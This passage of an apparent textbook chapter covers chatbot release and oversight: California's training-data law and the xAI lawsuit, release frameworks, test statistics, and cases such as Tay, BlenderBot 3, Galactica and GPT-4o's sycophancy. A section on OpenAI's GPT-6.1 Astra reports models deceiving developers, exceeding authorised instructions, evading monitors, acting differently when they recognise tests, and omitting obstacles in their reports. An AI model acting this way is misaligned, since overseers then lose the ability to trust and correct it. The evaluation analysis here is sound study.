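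Shen and colleagues are right about this reader, mainly because of the specification gap. Even if AB 2013 were perfectly enforced, she would get an accurate description of something other than what she needs to know.

Other readers get more from the summaries. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that Grok trained on her drawings. A summary may give her a source and a range of dates to check, but it won't tell her whether her drawings were used. Defenders of the laws are also thinking more of regulators, journalists and researchers than of ordinary users. In a brief reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, where a model has been trained on the questions used to test it.

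CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an American policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that without disclosure nobody can tell whether a company has done it. The filtering experiments support the first claim for biology, at least for open models. But the disclosures AB 2013 requires can't show whether the removal worked, because a developer could truthfully write that it had filtered out hazardous material even if its filter missed half of it. To judge the filter, an outsider would need to know its recall, the share of hazardous material it caught, and neither law requires developers to report error rates.

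The law's defenders have better evidence on enforcement. None of the six large developers had a summary in January, and all of them have one now. The obvious explanation is that fines were approaching, although companies may also have needed time to work out the rules, as Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv. The law has changed what companies publish, but it is much less clear that it has changed which data they use.

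Some of the shortcomings are easy to fix. Blankvoort and colleagues want developers to keep the official title, put the summary with the model's other documents and mark questions that don't apply, so that a blank isn't ambiguous. The AI Office could also demand the domain list, which is already part of its template. Shen and colleagues suggest either requiring more disclosure or developing technical ways to verify claims while revealing less. A service that let the illustrator check whether one drawing was in the collection would answer her question without publishing the collection, although cropped and altered copies would make some answers uncertain.

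### xAI v. Bonta

Whether a government may require such disclosures is disputed. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. The next day, the company posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

The first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A rival that learned which sources xAI uses could collect the same ones. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 helps this claim, because a company that built a dataset before the law existed had more reason to expect it could keep the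 details private.

The second claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak. The strength of this claim depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would have to show that the law serves a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test applies to purely factual disclosures about a product. xAI also argued that the law is too vague to follow because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset".

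On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement and so had the right to sue. But he found that xAI's trade secrets argument described the industry in general terms and did not identify anything distinctive about the company's own datasets or cleaning methods. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

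Free speech was xAI's best argument. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but he could suspend the law only if xAI was likely to win. He did not decide whether California had demanded more than it needed.

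xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation that might have been expected to distrust compelled speech sided with the state. It argued for a relaxed test because accurate information about products helps the public. If the judges instead chose strict scrutiny, the effects would go well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists safety-disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois that could fall with AB 2013, though the law's supporters interviewed there think such a ruling unlikely.

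The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their summaries. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. California's safest answer is that it requires very little information. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without apparent difficulty, and Sokhansanj points out that if the state accepts those as sufficient, xAI can hardly claim that complying would expose its secrets. This argument would help California win, but would also commit the state to summaries too general for the illustrator to find her drawings or for a researcher to judge a filter.

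## Deciding whether and how to release a chatbot

After training a chatbot and documenting its data, a developer has to decide who may use the chatbot and in what form. The form determines how much the developer can learn from people's use of the chatbot and how much the developer can undo if it proves harmful.

### Forms of release

The table lists forms of release roughly from most closed to most open. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

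| Form | Who can use it | What the developer can observe | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Staff and hired testers | Every conversation, and the testers can explain what they were trying to do | Everything |
| Invited preview | Chosen customers or researchers, often in growing groups | Every conversation, though keen users are over-represented | Anyone's access |
| Public demo | Anyone, perhaps above a certain age or in one country | Conversations that users agree to share, and their ratings | The service, but not the screenshots |
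| API | Companies that build the model into their own products | Requests and replies, often without knowing who is typing | A customer's access, which may break the customer's product |
| Weights on request | Approved researchers | What the researchers choose to report | Permission to use the model, though copies may survive |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

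A developer can keep a model's weights closed at first and release them later, but it can't take them back once they are released. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to allow more safety tests. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, one concern was that the company could not retract the weights after release. OpenAI released the model that August.

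Keeping a model closed also hinders research. Google cited safety when it decided against a public demo of Meena, a chatbot it described in 2020, and it did not publish the weights either. Dinan and colleagues point out that other researchers then found it hard to reproduce Google's experiments. O'Brien and colleagues also needed model weights for the experiments in which they tried to restore filtered knowledge.

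### The framework of Dinan and colleagues

In 2021, Dinan and colleagues proposed eight topics for a research group to work through before a release. They applied the topics to a hypothetical group that has trained a chatbot on English conversations from the internet and wants to publish the weights, open a demo on a website, or both.

1. Intended use: the group writes down what the release is for and asks whether that purpose requires this form of release. A demo might serve to collect conversations, or only to let the public see what current models can do.
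2. Audience: it estimates how many people will use the chatbot, which languages they speak and how much they know about the technology. Weights mostly reach people who can program, but the group can't tell how many. It can cap the number of people using a demo, though they are more likely to misjudge what the chatbot can do.
3. Possible effects: it lists benefits and harms, starting with what happened after similar releases. One exercise is to ask how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopia.
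4. Measurement: it estimates how often the chatbot misbehaves, using automatic tools or human judges, and tries out the demo on a small group that resembles the intended audience.
5. Wider viewpoints: it consults experts in other fields and communities that the chatbot could affect.
6. Policies: for weights, it considers a restrictive licence, release on request, or a staged release that starts with a less risky version. For a demo, it can require a password and a minimum age, limit the number of users, and cut off anyone who abuses the system.
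7. Transparency: it publishes a model card with the weights. Visitors to a demo get a short notice that they are talking to a machine, who runs it and what may go wrong, because many people skip a long one.
8. Feedback: it gives users a way to report problems and plans how their reports will change the model.

Dinan and colleagues meant the framework as guidance and did not want it to block useful research except in extreme cases. It sets no failure rate above which a group should withhold its chatbot, and it gives nobody outside the group the power to block a release. They do mention a stricter idea from the design literature, the value dam, which rules out any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose. A group could agree on its value dams before testing, for example that it won't release a chatbot that gives out private addresses. This would make it harder to explain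 away a bad result just before launch.

### What the SafetyKit tests miss

For the fourth step, the team assembled a free set of tests, which it later presented as SafetyKit. The test for the instigator effect (a chatbot producing harm itself) sends the chatbot 180 messages of each of four kinds. Three detectors check the replies: the word list Google used to clean C4, the toxicity classifier Perspective, and a classifier for remarks unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one detector flagged. BlenderBot here is the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 2020, and Kuki is an older kind of chatbot that mostly follows hand-written rules.

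| Messages sent | BlenderBot | DialoGPT | GPT-2 | Kuki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite conversation | 2.8% | 8.9% | 12.8% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary tweets | 15.0% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Openly abusive messages | 28.3% | 44.4% | 40.6% | 26.7% |
| Deliberate attempts to trap a chatbot | 23.3% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 9.4% |

All four chatbots seem to handle messages meant to trap them better than messages that are merely rude. Dinan and colleagues suspect that the trick messages are subtler, so either the chatbot doesn't understand them or the detectors miss the offence.

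The detectors missed more than half of the unsafe messages in a labelled set of 500. The classifier caught 49% of them, Perspective caught 35% and the word list caught 7%. The classifier also wrongly flagged more safe messages than the other two. For example, it flagged a BlenderBot reply for mentioning a preference for whiskey, possibly because the other person might have been under age.

The yea-sayer test, which checks whether a chatbot goes along with harmful statements, is less reliable. The chatbot is sent 510 insulting generalisations, such as "Women are unintelligent", and its replies are checked for agreement. One method counts any reply without a negation as agreement, and it found that DialoGPT agreed only 4% of the time. But over half of DialoGPT's replies began with "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase it had picked up from Reddit, and went on to agree. The method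 missed these because they contain "don't". A classifier given both the statement and the reply labelled 72% of DialoGPT's replies offensive.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. The team phrased each insult three ways, for instance by adding "I think" or "usually". For the smallest BlenderBot, a tool that measures whether a reply sounds positive rated the replies to all three versions the same only 29% of the time. A developer that tests only one phrasing of each insult will therefore learn little about how the chatbot responds to the others.

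Dinan and colleagues describe the tests as a first check that can reveal particular faults but can't prove that a chatbot has none, and they recommend reading the conversations as well as the scores. None of the tests covers leaks of personal data, so a chatbot like Luda could pass them all.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a team holds 3,000 test conversations with its chatbot and finds nothing harmful in any of them. If each conversation has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the team looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

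(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. For a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, that would mean up to about 1,000 harmful ones daily. A chatbot that gives no flagged replies to SafetyKit's 180 polite messages could still have a failure rate of up to 1.7%.

To bring the limit down to 1 in a million, the team would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. At two minutes each, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work for one person. If one conversation contained a failure, the team would need about 4.7 million in total.

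An automatic detector could replace most of the human reading, but it would miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones. If it catches only 49% of harmful replies, as the best detector in SafetyKit did, then 3,000 conversations without a flag put the upper limit on harmful conversations at about 2 in 1,000, twice what it would be if the detector caught them all. Even a much better detector, with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 30,000 harmless conversations out of 3 million, and someone would have to check them.

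The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of those the chatbot will have in public. Adversarial users break this assumption because they search for inputs that make the chatbot fail. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then post the wording that worked, as Luda's users did. If 5,000 people paste in a prompt that works every time, the chatbot produces 5,000 harmful replies, even if the test found a low average failure rate.

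It makes sense for a developer to test for attacks separately and to measure how much effort a successful attack takes, for example by recording the share of skilled testers who get a harmful reply within an hour. The developer also has to repeat both kinds of test after changing the model or the system prompt, because the old results came from a different chatbot.

### Five releases, 2019–2022

Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, in November 2019. It released the weights but left out the decoder, the code that turns the model's predictions into replies, and warned that the output could be offensive. Decoders are fairly standard, however, and other programmers soon published their own. Dinan and colleagues used an ordinary search procedure to get the DialoGPT results in the table. Leaving out the decoder made the model a little harder to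 use but no safer, and Microsoft could not see what people did with it.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator rather than a chatbot, in stages over nine months. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how to detect it. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the full model added little risk from more convincing text.

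The staged release worked partly because the model sizes differed in ability, so OpenAI could compare them at each step. But two Brown University graduates, who had also made the open imitation of GPT-2's training data that Gehman's team audited, recreated the full model. They published their copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A staged release of weights therefore delays access only until competitors catch up.

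Meta released BlenderBot 3 in several ways in August 2022. Anyone could download the smallest version, while researchers had to apply for the largest. Before using the public demo, visitors had to confirm that they understood the chatbot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to provoke such statements. They could untick a box to avoid sharing a conversation for research.

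Shuster and colleagues describe several layers of protection in the demo. A classifier and a keyword list checked the user's message and the bot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. Users could click on a message to see what the bot had searched for, or give it a thumbs-down and choose a reason. These measures cover most of Dinan's framework, and Y-Lan Boureau worked on both papers. However, the classifier was separate from the model, so someone who downloaded the weights could leave it out.

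Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, journalists and other users had got it to claim that Donald Trump was still president, repeat antisemitic stereotypes, and call Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, creepy and manipulative. Meta kept the demo open and reported on 8 August that a quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages, flagging 0.11% as inappropriate. That is about 290 messages, and probably an undercount, because a user who likes an antisemitic remark has no reason to report it.

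On 15 November 2022, Meta opened its next demo, for Galactica, a model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta presented it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write about the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta warned on the website that language models can make things up, but Galactica's inventions had the format and tone of real scientific writing, so a reader who saw one away from the website might have believed it. Meta closed the demo on 17 November but left the weights available, so people could still use the model, though less easily.

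Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. It called the free service a research preview and asked for feedback. The first limitation it listed was that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Altman said more than a million people had signed up within five days.

ChatGPT invented facts too, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why it stayed open. OpenAI had made more modest claims for it and had used people's ratings to fine-tune it to refuse many harmful requests. It was also useful for so many things that users forgave the errors. Calling it a "preview" probably mattered less, because Meta had also given warnings. The launch still did some harm. On 5 December, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because its volunteers could not keep up with the number of wrong ones.

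### GPT-6.1 Astra

Four years later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT. It confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. One checked whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

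Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra 6.1 showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults may have come with a capability that users want. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray writes that the company would not release the model. Both descriptions are consistent with *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), which says OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model.

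OpenAI's written criteria leave much to judgement. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability and commits the company not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This rule covers a model's capabilities, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already revising the framework in August.

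OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra shows more clearly what the company looks for. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment check that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal use, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast Company Middle East reports that on another test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the test had 100 cases, finding none would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

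GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. OpenAI released it despite this decline, so a worse result on one measure does not automatically stop a release. The company appears to weigh the results together and give heavy weight to deception and overstepping.

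OpenAI's next release supports this reading. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two reported faults of GPT-6.1. To judge whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 to the same standard, an outsider would need both models' scores and the limit the company applied.

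Outside tests can also give a different picture. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson notes that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Such awareness also makes good results less reassuring, since a model may behave better in a test it recognises than in public. Mowshowitz found more signs of this awareness reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, and argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, unchanged scores mean that safety is getting worse.

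### Learning from the public at the public's risk

The best argument for public release is that closed tests are too small and too artificial. BlenderBot 3's users rated 260,000 messages within days, over 350 times the 720 that SafetyKit's instigator test sends. A fault that affects one message in 50,000 would probably never appear in the SafetyKit test, but would appear about five times in the demo. Real users also ask about things no tester has thought of. Publishing the conversations, as Meta planned to do, lets other researchers learn from them without running their own demo.

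However, the people who bear the risk often did not accept the terms. When a Stanford researcher asked BlenderBot 3 who was a terrorist, it named Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, who had no part in the conversation. Stack Overflow's volunteers had not agreed to check ChatGPT's answers. Dinan and colleagues raise the same problem of who is harmed and who benefits with a hypothetical companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. Someone who adds up the effects might release it, while someone who puts the rights of the few first might not.

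Even users who click "agree" may not know what they are accepting. A warning that a chatbot may say offensive things is enough for an adult who wants to see what it will say about Mark Zuckerberg, but not for someone who asks it about painkillers and trusts the answer. In the United States, federally funded experiments on people normally need approval from an ethics board, but a company that opens a demo to learn how people use it usually does not.

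Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to decide, because companies make money by having the best model on the market and their rivals may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that something similar had already happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one. An outside assessor would remove the conflict of interest, but it would face the same uncertainty about rare failures as the company.

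A staged release gets much of the benefit of public use at a lower risk. If 3,000 test conversations produce no harm, the worst plausible rate is about 1 harmful conversation in 1,000, so the developer could allow 1,000 public conversations a day and expect at most about one harmful one daily. After a month without any, the chatbot has had 30,000 clean conversations and the worst plausible rate falls to 1 in 10,000, so the developer can allow 10,000 a day at the same risk. A second clean month would justify 100,000 a day, and a third would bring the total to over 3 million conversations and justify a million a day. This calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure and that later users resemble the early ones, so each increase needs fresh tests against attackers.

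If the harm is limited to insults and silly answers, one harmful conversation a day may be acceptable given what the developer learns, provided that the developer tells users what to expect and quickly corrects falsehoods about other people. But even one usable set of instructions for a biological weapon would be too many, and closing the demo would not undo the disclosure. A developer has to address dangers of that kind in closed tests with experts, and keep the chatbot closed if those tests can't establish whether it is safe to release.

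## Controlling what a released chatbot learns and reads

A staged release works only if the chatbot still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. New data can change that behavior in two ways. Training on users' conversations and ratings changes the parameters, and the effect lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. Text that the chatbot reads while answering, such as the system prompt or a fetched post, does not change the parameters, so its influence ends when the operator removes it. But the operator has little time to check a fetched post, because the chatbot may use it within seconds.

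### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to research how machines learn to converse. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016), Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China, had held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident.

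Users soon got Tay to post racist and sexist messages. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, but Tay was posting about 100 a minute, too many for people to read before they went out. After 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, the company took Tay offline.

A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised the next day in the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the vulnerability this group exploited, which he did not identify.

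Many of the offensive tweets appeared because users told Tay to repeat a sentence and Tay posted it, which requires no learning. But the reply about the Holocaust did not come from this trick, and outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built in the repeat function or Tay learned it. They also don't know whether Tay retrained on tweets during the day, stored users' phrases for later replies, or only responded to cues in the current conversation. Each would need a different repair: restoring an earlier model, deleting the stored phrases, or changing how Tay handled a conversation.

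The public evidence shows that users got Tay to post racism, but not that the chatbot learned racism from Twitter in a day, as people often claim. Either way, the case is a good argument against letting strangers change a chatbot's behaviour without a check.

On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck sending people the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. More than 200,000 followers could see these tweets. Microsoft took Tay offline again and released a successor, Zo, that December.

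### How BlenderBot 3 collected feedback

Meta designed a slower process for BlenderBot 3, which Shuster and colleagues describe:

1. **Consent.** The terms of use allowed Meta to publish selected conversations and told users not to mention names, addresses or phone numbers. Software also removed identifying details before anyone annotated the text or trained on it. Users could withhold individual conversations.
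2. **Feedback.** Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or something else. The bot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done instead.
3. **Delay.** Training waited for a large batch of conversations, so someone who taught the bot an insult in the morning could not change what it told a stranger in the afternoon, at least through training.
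4. **Filtering.** Before training, the team planned to remove feedback from users who seemed careless or malicious.
5. **Retraining and comparison.** The team would train a new version on the remaining data and compare it with the old one.

The researchers also tested which kind of feedback helped most, using paid workers and an older model, BlenderBot 2. The workers judged 33.2% of its replies good. Training on written comments raised this to 37.0%, and the better of two methods for using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised it to 37.8%. When the workers identified the step that had failed, such as a poor search query, and corrected it, the share rose to 42.0%. Combining these corrections with the ratings raised it to 47.0%.

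A correction is more useful than a thumbs-down, because a developer can't tell from a thumbs-down whether the bot searched for the wrong thing, chose a bad web page or misread a good one. But corrections take more effort, and users of the public demo seldom even rated messages. They liked 4% of the largest model's messages and disliked about 3%.

### Separating helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated malicious feedback to find out how much damage it can do. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Each user supplied about ten. In the main tests, half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls.

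Real trolls behave in different ways, so the team tested six kinds. Some gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while others always answered "safe". The hardest to deal with were "gaslight trolls", who supplied only subtle insults and labelled them all "safe".

The filters look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data:

1. Divide the messages into several groups.
2. Train a model on all the groups except one, and have it predict the labels in the group it has not seen. Repeat this for each group.
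3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels. One filter deletes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Another deletes everything from a user who disagrees too often. A combined filter removes the worst users and then the suspicious labels of those who remain.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with equal weight on safe and unsafe ones. "Perfect removal" shows what a filter could achieve if it identified the bad labels without error.

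| Who gave the bad labels | No filter | Removing labels | Removing users | Combined filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls who usually reverse the label | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with subtle messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Trolls who always answer "safe" | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Trolls who always answer "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
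| Careless users who often guess | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at users as well as labels helps because a troll rarely stops after one message. Filtering by user alone removes too much, since a troll who lies 80% of the time still gives some correct labels. Against the ordinary trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of what it removed was good, which matters when there are only 200 messages to learn from.

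A gentler method gives each label a trust score:

trust = *α* × (fit of this label) + (1 − *α*) × (average fit of the user's other labels).

"Fit" is the probability that the checking model gives to the label the user chose. Suppose the model gives a message a 40% chance of being safe, and the user has marked it safe. With *α* at 0.5, the score is 0.65 if the user's other labels have an average fit of 0.9, and 0.3 if their average is 0.2. A developer using a threshold of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and drop it in the second. This method reduced the error against ordinary trolls to 15% and did no damage when everyone was honest.

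No filter improved on ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most made the classifier much worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the checking model had no correctly labelled subtle insults to learn from. The most obvious remedy is for the developer to ask trusted people to label some, so that the model can compare the trolls' labels with theirs.

The simulation measures the error rates of a small safety classifier, not those of a chatbot. The team also tried the trust score on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3 that paid workers had rated. The users had not labelled their own messages, so an existing safety classifier supplied the scores. The team again identified bad messages more accurately by taking account of a user's other messages.

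### What the public's feedback was worth

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations that users had with the BlenderBot 3 demo in its first three and a half months, and classed 26% of them as adversarial. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary.

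Paid workers then judged a sample, rating 83% of the bot's messages good but only 66% of the users'. In adversarial conversations, 23% of users' messages were inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the bot's. A model that imitated its users would have become ruder. When the team added all the users' messages to the training data of a small version of BlenderBot 3, its quality score fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

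The users' ratings were better than their conversation but hard to interpret. Workers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked and 83% of those they had not rated. But workers also approved of 53% of the replies that users had marked nonsensical and 46% of those marked inappropriate. Judging by the workers' sample, 1.1% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged.

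Malice explains only part of this disagreement. Workers often agreed with the ratings that people gave in adversarial conversations, so someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly. The workers may also have misjudged what the user needed, since they had not asked the question themselves.

The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether a person would call a reply good. When trained on about 94,000 ratings from users, it matched the workers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. Training on 23,000 ratings from workers instead gave 88.8%, and combining both sources gave 89.2%.

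Filtering out trolls helped much less here than in the simulation. Using paid ratings helped far more than filtering, even with only a quarter as many ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because other workers created the test. Even so, a developer with money for only one measure should probably pay people to label a sample of real conversations.

The team next used the reward model to label the bot's old replies, then trained BlenderBot 3 to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The result, BlenderBot 3x, had 175 billion parameters, like the original. In conversations that seemed safe, workers rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%. In a small public test with 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

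In tests on a smaller version of the chatbot, this training improved general quality, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model scored too many things besides safety, and that some of the "good" examples were unsafe.

Training the model to answer unsafe messages with a fixed line proposing another subject made almost every reply safe, but the model also used the line in harmless conversations, and its quality score fell to 39.7%. The solution was to vary the line so that it named the topic, and to train the model not to use it in harmless conversations. After that, 99.6% of replies in the hostile conversations were safe, and the quality score returned to 90.4%.

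The mix of users also changed over time. Before the official launch, Meta attracted some visitors with a small advertising campaign, and they were much less hostile than later users. After news coverage and social media posts, far more people wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. A troll filter tuned on early visitors may therefore not suit later ones.

### GPT-4o and the trouble with honest ratings

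A trust score can't help when most users are honest but their ratings still make the model worse. OpenAI had this problem with its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users.

Besides the extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

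OpenAI has not published the weights of these signals, but a simple example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose a frank reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply wins when

0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*,

that is, when *w* is below one third. At a weight of 30%, training favours frankness, and at 40% it favours flattery. No user has lied, and nobody has labelled flattery as good advice. People have just clicked on what pleased them at the time.

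Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm from malicious users, so they did not cover cases where the model encourages a sincere user to do something rash. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but it did not measure flattery in any test that could affect the launch.

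Another weakness of the trial was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that the update had used as a reward. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering people would therefore do well on those measures. OpenAI went with the positive numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

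OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat faults in behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. Volunteers could report faults that annoy them, but they may enjoy flattery as much as everyone else did.

### Grok's unauthorised prompt

Reading fresh text makes a chatbot more current but not more truthful. Shuster and colleagues asked BlenderBot 3 about recent news and compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model that could not search the web. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of the pairs but more truthful in only 51%, practically a tie. It often copied from its search results, even when they were old or wrong.

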